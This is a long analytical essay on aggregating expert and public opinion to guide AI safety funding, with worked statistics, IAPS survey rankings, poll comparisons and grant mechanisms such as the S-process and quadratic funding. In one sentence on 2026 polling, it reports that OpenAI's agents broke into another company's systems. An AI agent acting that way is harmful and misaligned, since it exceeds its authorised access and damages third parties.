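| Option L | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Option M | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Both options have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Most experts are neutral about M, with a few on either side. On L, the panel is split in half and nobody is neutral. The funder should find out why before deciding on L, but it will only see the split if the report gives the number of people who chose each answer. With a panel of 14, these counts take one line per option.

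When the panel is split, it helps to show who is on each side. If the supporters of L all work in computer security and the opponents all work in academia, the two groups may have had different projects in mind. If the split has nothing to do with background, the comments may explain it. Some disputes about facts are cheap to settle. When half the panel thinks a method will work and half thinks it won't, for example, a $200,000 pilot may be worth more than another round of ratings. More evidence won't settle a dispute about values, so whoever is responsible for the funding has to take a side and say so.

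Averaging budgets can be worse than averaging ratings. Suppose half the panel would put all $10 million into a secure computing facility that costs $8 million, and the other half would put it all into a training programme that costs $7 million. The average budget gives each project $5 million, which is too little for either and is a split that no panellist proposed. The funder would do better to publish both budgets, with the number of people who backed each, and choose between them.

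A funder can also compare the results under different rules. If a project wins under the mean, the median and equal shares, the funder can go ahead without choosing among the rules. Projects that win under only one rule belong on a separate list, with the rule named next to each.

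## Testing whether the results are stable

A ranking can change for at least six reasons, each with its own test.

| What can change the result | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Who happened to answer | Resample the respondents and recalculate the ranking |
| The wording | Give random halves of the sample different versions |
| How the list splits or merges options | Merge the closest options, or split the broadest, and compare |
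| The aggregation rule | Run the same answers through other rules |
| Strategic answers | Add or remove a few extreme ballots, and leave out people's ratings of their own field |
| Events | Ask the same people again, once soon afterwards and once some months later |

Most of these tests need only the answers the organisers already have. The tests for wording and events need new ones.

### Rank intervals and rank correlation

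To resample a survey of 53 people, a computer picks 53 names from the list of respondents, returning each name to the list after picking it. Some people come up twice and others not at all. The computer ranks the options using the answers of the people it picked, then repeats the process a thousand times. An option's 95% rank interval is the range of its ranks after removing the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5%. The computer should pick people rather than individual ratings, because a generous respondent may have raised the scores of a whole category.

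IAPS published the variance of the ratings (the square of the standard deviation) for the areas where its experts agreed and disagreed most. This is enough for a rough estimate without resampling:

| Research area | Score | Rough 95% range | Published rank | Ranks that match the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 19.7 | 16.9–22.5 | 4 | 1 to 16 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 18.6 | 17.0–20.2 | 6 | 3 to 16 |
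| Building AI systems whose safety can be verified | 13.1 | 8.2–17.9 | 45 | 11 to 71 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because this estimate holds every other area's score fixed and treats the importance and tractability ratings as independent. Even detecting hidden abilities, which had the most ratings of any area (16 on each question), could plausibly rank anywhere from 3rd to 16th. So a funder should treat areas with overlapping intervals as one group and use other information to choose among them.

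A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings of the same options are. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The usual version is Spearman's:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × S ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options and S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. If the first and second of five options swap places, each moves by one rank, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. A swap between fourth and fifth would also give 0.9, but a funder with money for three options could ignore it. It therefore helps to also report how many of the options above the funding line stay there.

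### One changed answer in the 2025 survey

All three people who rated the importance of the top IAPS area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, gave it a 5. If one of them had answered differently, and its mean tractability had stayed at 4.25, the area would have lost first place:

| One person's importance rating | Mean importance | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (as published) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1 |
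| 4 | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6 |

Resampling wouldn't reveal the uncertainty in an importance rating based on three specialists who all answered 5. Any three answers picked from three 5s are also 5s, so the rating would be exactly 5 in all thousand runs. Resampling only reuses answers people gave, so it can't produce the 4 that a fourth specialist might have given. But three 5s are weak evidence that nearly all specialists would answer 5. If only half of them would, three chosen at random would still all answer 5 one time in eight.

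The simplest remedy is to raise the minimum number of ratings. Requiring five on each question instead of three would have left 42 of the 76 ranked areas and removed four of the top five, including the tests for biological weapons and hacking. These areas may well be excellent, so the organisers should seek more ratings before dropping them. IAPS made some effort to do this in February 2025, when it invited another 45 experts for the categories with the fewest answers so far.

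The other remedy keeps every area but pulls averages based on few ratings towards the overall average. One way is to add a few imaginary ratings to each area, all equal to the overall average, which was 3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability across the 76 areas. The top area's importance averaged 5 from three ratings. Adding four imaginary ratings lowers it to (3 × 5 + 4 × 3.82) ÷ 7, or 4.33. An area with 16 real ratings moves much less.

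| Research area | Importance ratings | Published score and rank | Adjusted score and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 3 | 21.25 (1st) | 16.8 (3rd) |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 3 | 20.22 (2nd) | 16.2 (8th) |
| Testing for deception and scheming | 4 | 20.19 (3rd) | 16.7 (4th) |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 19.70 (4th) | 17.7 (1st) |
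| Testing for hacking ability | 4 | 19.13 (5th) | 16.2 (9th) |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 16 | 18.59 (6th) | 17.5 (2nd) |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 17.40 (14th) | 16.5 (5th) |

The rank correlation between the old and new orders of the published top ten is only 0.56, but eight of the ten areas stay in the top ten. The survey is therefore decent evidence of which areas belong in the top group, but poor evidence of their order.

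The number of imaginary respondents is a judgment call. With one, the published leader stays first, but with two it falls behind oversight of agents. The number should be larger when people disagree a lot about each area, and smaller when the areas truly differ a lot. The organisers can estimate both from the data.

### Wording, merged options and other rules

Random assignment is the standard way to test wording. *General attitudes toward AI* describes how the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, used it for a question about whether AI and robots need careful management. With 600 people in each half, a difference of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 specialists in each half, the difference would have to exceed about 28 points, so a small panel needs another method. Each panellist could answer both versions a few weeks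 apart, with half the panel starting with each version.

Comparing polls from different organisations is a cheaper but weaker test. In September 2026, a poll by Reuters and the polling company Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% thought the effect was positive, and the other half weren't sure or didn't answer (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A month later, an Ipsos poll for two news organisations found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026)).

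Hostility to AI was 18 points higher in the October poll than in September's, but half of September's respondents were undecided and almost everyone took a side in October. The polls therefore don't show that hostility rose by that much in a month. If opinion hadn't changed at all, the undecided half must have split 31 to 18 in favour of AI once they had to choose. This is only a guess, because the wordings also differed.

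The organisers can test the option list by merging options that overlap. The two IAPS areas on hacking, for example, ranked fifth and ninth. Averaging their ratings gives one area with a score of 18.59, tied with detecting hidden abilities, and moves the 11th area into the top ten. This is an approximation, because people might rate a merged description differently. A larger survey could show half its sample the merged list.

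The top of the IAPS ranking depends less on the aggregation rule than on the number of ratings. Adding importance and tractability instead of multiplying them leaves the first eight areas in the same order, apart from two ties. Ranking the areas by the lower of their two averages keeps the top five within the first seven places. That rule also moves controlling access to model weights from 44th to a tie for 67th, because of its low tractability. So changing the rule mainly affects options that are strong on one question and weak on the other. A rule that stretches the scale can have a much larger effect, as converting a 5 into 100 did for the AI security agenda.

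### Strategic answers

People who want money for one area can rate it 5 and its rivals 1, whatever they really think. No ballot can fully prevent this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance either lets one person decide the result or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Organisers can only limit the distortion and check how large it might be.

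One check is to add two hypothetical respondents who answer 5 to both questions. In the IAPS survey, fitting a model to several value systems at once ranked 19th, with four ratings averaging 4.00 on each question. Adding the two respondents would raise its score from 16.0 to 18.8 and move it to sixth. They would move theoretical work on evaluation, which had about 15 ratings, only from 24th to 19th.

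IAPS says that respondents may have forwarded the survey to experts it hadn't invited. A research group that passes a link around will naturally include people who believe in its work, so forwarding could skew the results without any dishonesty. Individual links that work only once would prevent forwarding. An outside organisation could hold the list of names, so that the survey team never learns who gave which answer.

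A funder can also test whether the prospect of money changes the answers. It could tell a random half of the panel that the results will guide grants, and tell the other half only that the results will appear in a report, provided both statements are true at the time. If people in the first half rate their own fields higher than people in the second half do, at least some of them are probably answering strategically. This test requires a fairly large panel. With a small one, it is more practical to leave out everyone's ratings of their own field and see which options drop.

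### Did opinion change in September 2026?

In September, 39% of Americans saw a negative effect, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos first asked the question in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The August figure apparently comes from a poll of 1,215 adults on 21–24 August, whose methods Ipsos (2026) describes.

Both polls have sampling error, so the margin on the change is larger than the margin on either figure:

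1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = 3.8 percentage points

The rise of 3 points is smaller than that margin. If opinion hadn't changed, two samples of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight. Because the percentages are rounded, the measured rise could have been anything from 2 to 4 points. The increase may be real, but the poll can't establish that. For a 3-point change to reach the margin, each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents.

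Weighting can make the margin wider still. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports a margin of 3.8 points for 1,145 people, while an unweighted sample of that size would have a margin of 2.9. Some people in the poll counted more than six times as much as the average respondent, and others hardly counted. Ipsos's weights make little difference, since it gives a margin of 2.9 points for its August poll and the unweighted figure is 2.8. With weights as uneven as YouGov's, the margin on the Reuters/Ipsos change would be about 5 points.

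The comparison also does not show how the summer's AI incidents affected opinion. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, before both polls. Between the polls, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about human extinction, and leading AI companies called for a slowdown. A pollster would need a figure from before July to measure the effect of the attack.

### Lasting shifts and reactions to events

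Some longer poll series allow comparison over time. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI's effect on daily life in March 2026 and again in September. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* compares a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026 with one from August 2025.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison has a series that goes back further. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,700 adults interviewed in early 2020. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in a report with the same title, covered 2,519 adults interviewed in October 2025. The first report has an updated edition from 2022 and the second came out in June 2026, so anyone who went by the publication dates would get the length of the series wrong and might assume that the second survey reflects the events of 2026. Stevens Institute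 of Technology (2023) has a shorter series from the same period.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Does it span the 2026 incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | Yes |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Yes |
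| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | Yes |
| Support research on AI (Wisconsin) | 53.3%, 2020 | 61.2%, 2025 | No |
| AI will be mostly or very risky for me (Wisconsin) | 22.9%, 2020 | 24.1%, 2025 | No |
| The positives of AI in everyday life outweigh the negatives (Stevens) | 48%, 2021 | 38%, 2023 | No |

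General measures taken both before and after the incidents hardly changed, but opposition to using AI in military targeting rose 8 points. Even if the 2025 poll had reached only 1,000 voters, the margin of error on that change would be about 3.5 points, well below the rise. Something other than the incidents may have caused it, though, because agents hacking a company is not an obvious reason to turn against AI in warfare.

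In the Wisconsin series, the rise of 7.9 points in support for research is well outside the margin of about 2.7 points, while the change in personal risk is not. However, the university switched survey companies and rewrote its definition of AI. The newer definition gives examples such as medical research, which might make people more favourable, though it also mentions replacing humans. The question about wider risk changed from "democratic society" to "society", so the jump there from 32.8% to 48.6% says little about a trend. (For support for research, only the main table is safe to use. The newer report's breakdown by party repeats the figures for federal funding.)

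Pessimism had also been growing well before 2026. The Stevens figures fell between 2021 and 2023, and Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that a growing share of Americans saw a negative impact between April and August 2025. A pollster who found higher concern in late 2026 would have to work out how much of the rise would have happened without an incident. For instance, if concern had already been rising by half a point a month, that trend would account for 3 of the points gained over six months.

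YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18–21 September, when the warnings were still in the news. We won't know whether the rise in concern lasts until pollsters ask the same question again in early 2027. Funders who want to know what the public values should wait for that result before moving money in response to the poll.

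### Do the same people repeat their answers?

The overall result of a public survey can stay the same while many respondents change their answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. If everyone either had a firm opinion or tossed a coin, about 30% would have had a firm opinion. Converse concluded that many people answer questions on which they have no real view.

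Christopher Achen disagreed with Converse in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that vague questions caused much of the inconsistency, and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable once the analysis allowed for this. Both explanations matter for surveys about AI safety funding, since few members of the public have thought about the subject and the questions are often vague. Better wording will help if Achen is right. If Converse is right, respondents need information and time to think, or an easy way to say that they don't know.

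Random answers also distort the totals. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have a firm view, 200 for biosecurity and 100 for protecting jobs, and the other 700 choose between the two at random. Biosecurity will get about 55% in every repeat of the survey. That result looks stable, but it understates the two-to-one preference for biosecurity among people with a firm view.

None of the priority rankings covered so far includes a simple retest, in which the same people answer the same questions again without new information. Delphi rounds don't count because experts see the panel's answers between rounds. A pairwise survey can easily include a retest by showing each respondent two or three earlier pairs again, with the options in reverse order. If people choose the same option 90% of the time, their answers probably reflect real preferences, but if they do so only 60% of the time, most of them may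 be guessing.

We have better evidence on how stable experts' forecasts are. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

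These answers are very stable, but at least one group must be badly wrong, because the two final estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. A retest can't detect an error that people make consistently. For a funder whose decision depends on the chance of catastrophe, the choice of panelists matters far more here than the timing of the panel. The institute also runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions a standing group of experts and could show whether larger groups change their estimates as little.

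### Instability or learning

Experts should change their answers when the facts change. For example, if a funder puts $100 million into the top-ranked area, experts should rate that area as less tractable than before.

A short retest helps to show whether ratings change because of learning or noise. Suppose 40 specialists rate 20 areas, then rate them again two weeks later and a year later. Very little happens in two weeks, so if 30% of the ratings change in that time, the noise level is roughly 30%. If 32% differ from the originals after a year, the panel has learned almost nothing, or not much has happened. If 50% differ, some of the changes are probably real revisions.

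The pattern of the changes also helps distinguish noise from new evidence. Noise moves some ratings up and others down, while new evidence tends to move the ratings of one area in the same direction. If a new method makes it easier to monitor AI agents, ratings for agent monitoring should rise and ratings for data-centre security should stay about the same. The organisers can also ask anyone who moves a rating by two points or more to name the result, grant or event that changed their mind. People who can't name one may have read the question differently.

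For all this, the questionnaire has to link each person's answers across rounds, at least through an anonymous code.

### How often to repeat an exercise

It isn't worth repeating a public survey until opinion has probably moved by more than the margin on a change:

years to wait = margin on a change ÷ expected movement per year

With about 1,250 people in each survey, the margin of error on a change between two surveys is about 4 points. Opinion in the Stevens series moved by 5 points a year, which would justify a new survey after about ten months. Support for AI research in the Wisconsin series rose by about 1.4 points a year, which would justify one after nearly three years. So a funder could ask the public about its values every one to three years, depending on how quickly earlier answers have moved. After a major incident, the funder can ask sooner, but it should ask again three to six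 months later before changing a long-term budget.

Specialists' estimates of tractability go out of date faster, because they depend on current methods and funding. A yearly round seems reasonable, with an earlier one for any area where spending has doubled or a new result has changed what researchers can do. The earlier round can cover just the affected areas, plus a few unaffected ones to check for noise. Re-rating six affected areas takes a few minutes.

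IAPS has proposed a continuously updated "live" survey. This would keep the results current, but with so few ratings per area, the ranking could change sharply with each new response. If one more person answered 3 to both questions about testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, that area would drop from second place to a tie for 14th. A live ranking would need a standing panel, and a minimum number of ratings and a published rank interval for each area. Even then, it would be better to update the official ranking on fixed dates, so that nobody could time a grant decision to coincide with a favourable week.

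## How results enter funding decisions

A funder that trusts a ranking still has to decide how much influence to give it. In order of increasing influence, the funder can use the ranking as background reading, to set the topics of a call for proposals, as advice, as an input to a formula that sets the grants, or as a binding vote that allocates the money directly.

### Background reading

IAPS published its expert survey in May 2025 with advice for funders. For work costing less than $10 million over the next two years, it recommended independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments with many interacting agents. The advice is not binding, and IAPS tells readers to treat the results as only directional.

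IAPS also recommends training programmes for researchers and subsidised access to advanced models, neither of which was on the list that respondents rated. A funder should separate the respondents' ratings from the organisers' own recommendations.

The main weakness of treating surveys as background reading is that staff can cite the ones that support their views and forget the others. If staff wrote down their plans before opening the report, they could at least notice when they were doing this.

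### Topics for a call for proposals

In a call for proposals, the funder names the subjects and applicants suggest projects. Public input can help choose the subjects. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits on 1 October, an average of about $307,000 each. The foundation says community feedback and lessons from its 2025 round shaped the three priorities: community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. A safety funder could choose its subjects the same way, though none of this work is AI safety.

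Staff at funding organisations usually choose which AI safety work to fund. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research, from attacks that get round a model's safeguards to theory about how neural networks learn. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or more if the proposals were good enough. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of up to 300 words.

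Astralis Foundation's narrower call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The deadline is 23 October 2026, and the foundation expects to decide within eight weeks.

Government institutes work in a similar way. The British AI Security Institute's research agenda of May 2025 includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and alignment. The institute's staff set these priorities, but ministers answer to Parliament for it, so voters have an indirect say that they don't have over a private foundation.

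Staff have advantages over a panel in choosing topics. They know which proposals they rejected last year, which researchers are looking for work and what other funders are planning. They can also revise a topic list in an afternoon. But a small team has shared blind spots, and applicants will reshape their projects to fit the list. A funder could keep a tenth of the money for proposals outside the listed topics. If the best applications keep arriving in that category, the list is missing topics worth funding.

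Choosing topics also decides less about funding than it appears to. Open Philanthropy's $40 million came to about $1.9 million for each of its 21 areas, and the staff still had to choose among the proposals in each one. If a panel had picked the areas, the staff would have kept most of the power over what got funded.

### Advice from a panel

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform that sells funding advice. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, recruits evaluators to assess applications, write notes and debate with one another. Funders can follow one evaluator, combine advice from several, choose grants themselves after reading the notes, or leave without paying. No funder or evaluator can block someone else's grant.

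Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due by about 23 October 2026. The tentative funders included Jaan Tallinn, who would give $10 million if others put in another $10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, who would give about $5 million. The Lightcone Commons website now lists the first round's grants as decided.

Advice from trusted evaluators saves funders a lot of time. Habryka suggests about 50 hours for someone who wants to assess applications directly, about 10 for someone who needs to work out which evaluators to trust, and two or three for someone who brings a trusted evaluator along.

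Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their recommendation, so an evaluator whose recommendations bring in $5 million earns $100,000. This can attract good people to tedious work. It also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, whether or not their recommendations are right, and nobody will know for years which AI safety grants worked.

Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while a second has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Without a rule like this, each would have a reason to wait for the other to pay first.

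### A formula that sets the grants

The platform adapts a method that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used for years and calls the S-process. Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Habryka developed it. The S stands for simulation, according to SFF's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

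A round goes like this:

1. Applicants first seek a speculation grant, an early payment approved by people whom Tallinn or an adviser has chosen. With rare exceptions, only applicants who get one enter the round.
2. Each recommender (the fund's word for a panel member) draws a curve for every applicant worth considering. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. At its simplest it needs two numbers: the value of the first dollar, and the sum at which another dollar would add nothing.
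3. The recommenders read one another's notes, meet, argue and adjust their curves.
4. The funder reads the notes and draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much the next dollar is worth in each one's hands.
5. A program hands out the money in small steps. Each step goes to the recommender the funder values most at that point, who passes it to the applicant with the highest remaining value on the recommender's own curves.
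6. Everyone can change their curves and run the program again. The funder has the final say.

An invented example with two recommenders, Ana and Ben, shows how the curves become grants. All the curves are straight lines.

| Applicant | Ana: value of first dollar | Ana: value reaches zero at | Ben: value of first dollar | Ben: value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | $500,000 | 5 | $300,000 |
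| Q | 6 | $300,000 | 0 | – |
| R | 0 | – | 10 | $400,000 |

The funder has $600,000 to divide between two recommenders, Ana and Ben. She values the first dollar to each equally, but thinks Ana could use $1 million before running out of good ideas and Ben only $500,000. The program therefore gives Ana $400,000, twice the $200,000 it gives Ben.

Ana funds P until another dollar to P is worth only 6 to her. She then alternates between P and Q, keeping the value of another dollar to each about equal. She stops with $300,000 in P and $100,000 in Q, when another dollar to either is worth 4 to her. Ben puts his whole $200,000 into R because another dollar to R is always worth more to him than another dollar to P.

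| Applicant | Ana has $400,000, Ben $200,000 | Each has $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| P | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Q | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| R | $200,000 | $300,000 |

R gets a third of the money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. A committee that funded only what both members wanted would have rejected Q and R. If the funder came to trust Ben as much as it trusts Ana, R would get $100,000 more, even if the funder had never read R's application.

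Multiplying all of Ana's values by the same number would change nothing, because the program compares them only with one another. But the sum at which a curve reaches zero matters a lot. If Ana carelessly set that sum for P at $300,000 instead of $500,000, P would get $225,000 and Q would get $175,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately favours projects that one person is excited about, according to an abstract of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This makes sense when the best projects look odd to most people. It also lets through projects that look odd because they are bad, so the quality of the grants depends heavily on how well the funder judges the recommenders.

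### The fund's 2025 and 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in funding in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). It expected to distribute $34.92 million because some early payments exceeded the final recommendations. The previous year's total was $19.86 million, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

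Twelve recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks. The Freedom Track looked for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track looked for ways to help disempowered people. Both could still recommend any eligible applicant. The fund also created a simulated recommender by averaging everyone's curves.

| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | Sum expected beforehand | Sum recommended |
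|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Average of all recommenders | – | – | $3.58 million |

Freedom Track recommenders directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders presumably explain much of the difference.

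The announcement lists 88 recommendations, and in 30 of them all the money came from a single track. These six show how differently the sources could see an applicant (in thousands of dollars):

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (forecasts and scenarios) | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| AI Policy Institute (polling and advocacy) | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
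| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI (technical research) | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| GovAI (governance research) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| SecureBio (biosecurity) | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |

Without the Freedom Track, the recommendation for MIRI would have been $46,000 instead of $1.6 million, unless other recommenders had raised theirs in response. Two of the six Main Track recommenders run MIRI, so a conflict of interest may explain why that track recommended so little for MIRI. Three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they had connections to applicants.

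FAR AI and GovAI got most of their money through the simulated average. The simulated average seems to have helped applicants that many recommenders liked moderately but few ranked at the top. The main method tends to pass over such applicants.

About $9.7 million of the money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. This included $1.39 million of MIRI's total. For these grants, the recommenders set the maximum, and outside donors determine how much of it the applicant receives.

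In its larger 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, including $10–20 million through the Main Track, and to announce the main recommendations in September. It also added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with results due by the end of November.

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of that round's recommenders, describes a panel short of time. The fund had asked each person for 30 hours, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. The software had bugs, and several people seemed not to understand their own curves. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. After the writer objected, that recommender raised the limit for some applicants. The writer still likes the basic idea and calls the funding decisions moderately good, guessing that they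 probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

The head of the company behind the software replied that recommenders only had to skim the full set of roughly 200 proposals (up from about 120 in 2025) and form opinions on 50. The correction is reasonable, but 30 hours for 50 proposals is 36 minutes each, before subtracting time for meetings. The company also pointed to more than $8 million in speculation grants approved in April and May, which spared some applicants the five-month wait.

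In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the specific criticisms but remains positive about the process after four rounds as a recommender. He also spent far more than 30 hours in some rounds. As a remedy, he proposes letting evaluators ignore applications outside their fields, as Lightcone Commons does. A ranking of research areas could also help the fund decide which kinds of specialist to recruit before applications arrive.

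### Quadratic funding

Votes bind the funder most tightly. In quadratic funding, people vote by making gifts, and a sponsor adds money according to a formula:

project's total = (√gift 1 + √gift 2 + … + √gift n)²

A project that receives a hundred gifts of $1 gets (100 × √1)², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. A project that receives a single gift of $100 gets (√100)², or $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. The sponsor adds far more to many small gifts than to one large gift because many small gifts are evidence that many people value the project.

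The squares and roots address the problem that people give too little to projects whose benefits are shared. Suppose another dollar for a project would be worth one cent to each of 100 people. Together they would gain a dollar, but none of them would pay a dollar to get one cent back. Under quadratic funding, when each has already given $1, one more cent from any of them raises the project's total by about a dollar. That dollar is worth one cent to the giver, so she breaks even. People stop giving when the next dollar for the project is worth a dollar to the group.

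The proof assumes that people give for their own benefit and act separately, and that the sponsor has unlimited money. At least the first assumption is false for AI safety donors. If each of the 100 donors already cares about everyone's benefit, the same benefit enters the sum 100 times, and giving continues until the next dollar does only a cent's worth of good. The theory is therefore a weak reason to use the method for AI safety, although the method may still be a decent way to measure broad support.

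Sponsors have fixed budgets, so they scale the matches down to fit. Suppose project S has 100 gifts of $1 and project T has four gifts of $2,500. The formula gives S a match of $9,900 and T a match of $30,000, since (4 × 50)² is $40,000 and the donors have already given $10,000. If the sponsor has only half of the $39,900 needed, S gets $4,950 and T gets $15,000, so a project with four large donors can still get a bigger match than one with a hundred small donors.

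In 2024, Manifund, a charitable funding website, ran a quadratic funding round called EA Community Choice. It gave members of the effective altruism community between $100 and $800 each to assign to projects, and distributed $100,000 in matching funds according to their choices. The round was for community projects in general, not AI safety in particular. Because participants were spending money they had just received, their choices showed which projects they preferred but not how much of their own money they would give.

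### Donation elections

The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, has held donation elections since 2023. Users pay into a shared fund, which has totalled tens of thousands of dollars, and vote on which organisations receive the money. The 2023 winners were Rethink Priorities, a fund for new charities started by Charity Entrepreneurship, and an animal welfare fund. None of the three works mainly on AI safety, though Rethink Priorities does some work on it.

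Later elections used ranked ballots. The organisers eliminate the organisation with the fewest votes, transfer its votes to those voters' next choices, and repeat this until only the winners remain. This matters for a field with many similar groups. Suppose there are two winners, and 45 of 100 voters prefer AI safety but split 16, 15 and 14 among three groups, while an animal charity has 30 votes and a health charity has 25. If only first choices counted, AI safety would get nothing. With transfers, the 14 votes move to the other two AI safety groups (say seven each, making 23 and 22), and then the 22 move to the remaining AI safety group, which wins a place with 45 votes.

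### Popularity, collusion and fake accounts

Voters favour organisations they have heard of. A group with a newsletter can ask 5,000 readers for support, while a team that secures model weights may have no public following and may be unable to describe its best work. Forum users know more about AI safety than most people do, but they can't assess every candidate. A funder can limit the problem by having specialists approve a shortlist for voters to choose from, but this gives the specialists a veto.

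Fake accounts are especially profitable under quadratic funding. Someone who splits $100 evenly among k accounts raises the project's total from $100 to k × $100, so ten accounts produce $1,000. Identity checks help, but each one also deters some honest donors. In a ranked vote, a fake account adds only one ballot, so there is less to gain from cheating. The Forum has restricted voting to accounts created before it announced the election, so fake accounts created afterward can't vote.

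Real people can cheat the formula as well. If 100 applicants agree that each will give $1 to every project in the group, each applicant spends $100 and each project qualifies for $10,000. Identity checks don't catch this because every account is genuine. Some designs therefore reduce the match for pairs of donors who often give to the same projects. This also penalises honest donors who share a cause, and AI safety donors probably give to many of the same projects.

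Recommenders in the S-process can misstate their preferences too, for example by hiding their support for a popular applicant so that others fund it. But there are few recommenders, and colleagues can read their notes. Mowshowitz says that recommenders can game the system, but not without others noticing. A public vote lacks this safeguard, because nobody can question thousands of voters about their reasons.

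### Has any survey or panel changed a grant?

The panels' results clearly affect funding at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because the recommenders' curves are part of the calculation that sets the grant amounts. The breakdown by track shows whose curves mattered, but not what Tallinn would have done alone, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The effect of surveys on funding is much harder to judge. A survey report comes out before funders have had time to act on it, so evidence of its effect has to come from the funders. After the 2023 poll, OpenAI committed to research but named no sum. The 2025 poll question about a foundation to support the US standards agency was about an idea with no budget.

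A grant that matches a survey's advice does not prove that the survey influenced the funder. Open Philanthropy announced its 21 areas in February 2025, while IAPS was still collecting answers, so the survey could not have caused any similarities between that list and the top of the IAPS ranking. More likely, the people who wrote the list and the people who answered the survey had read the same papers.

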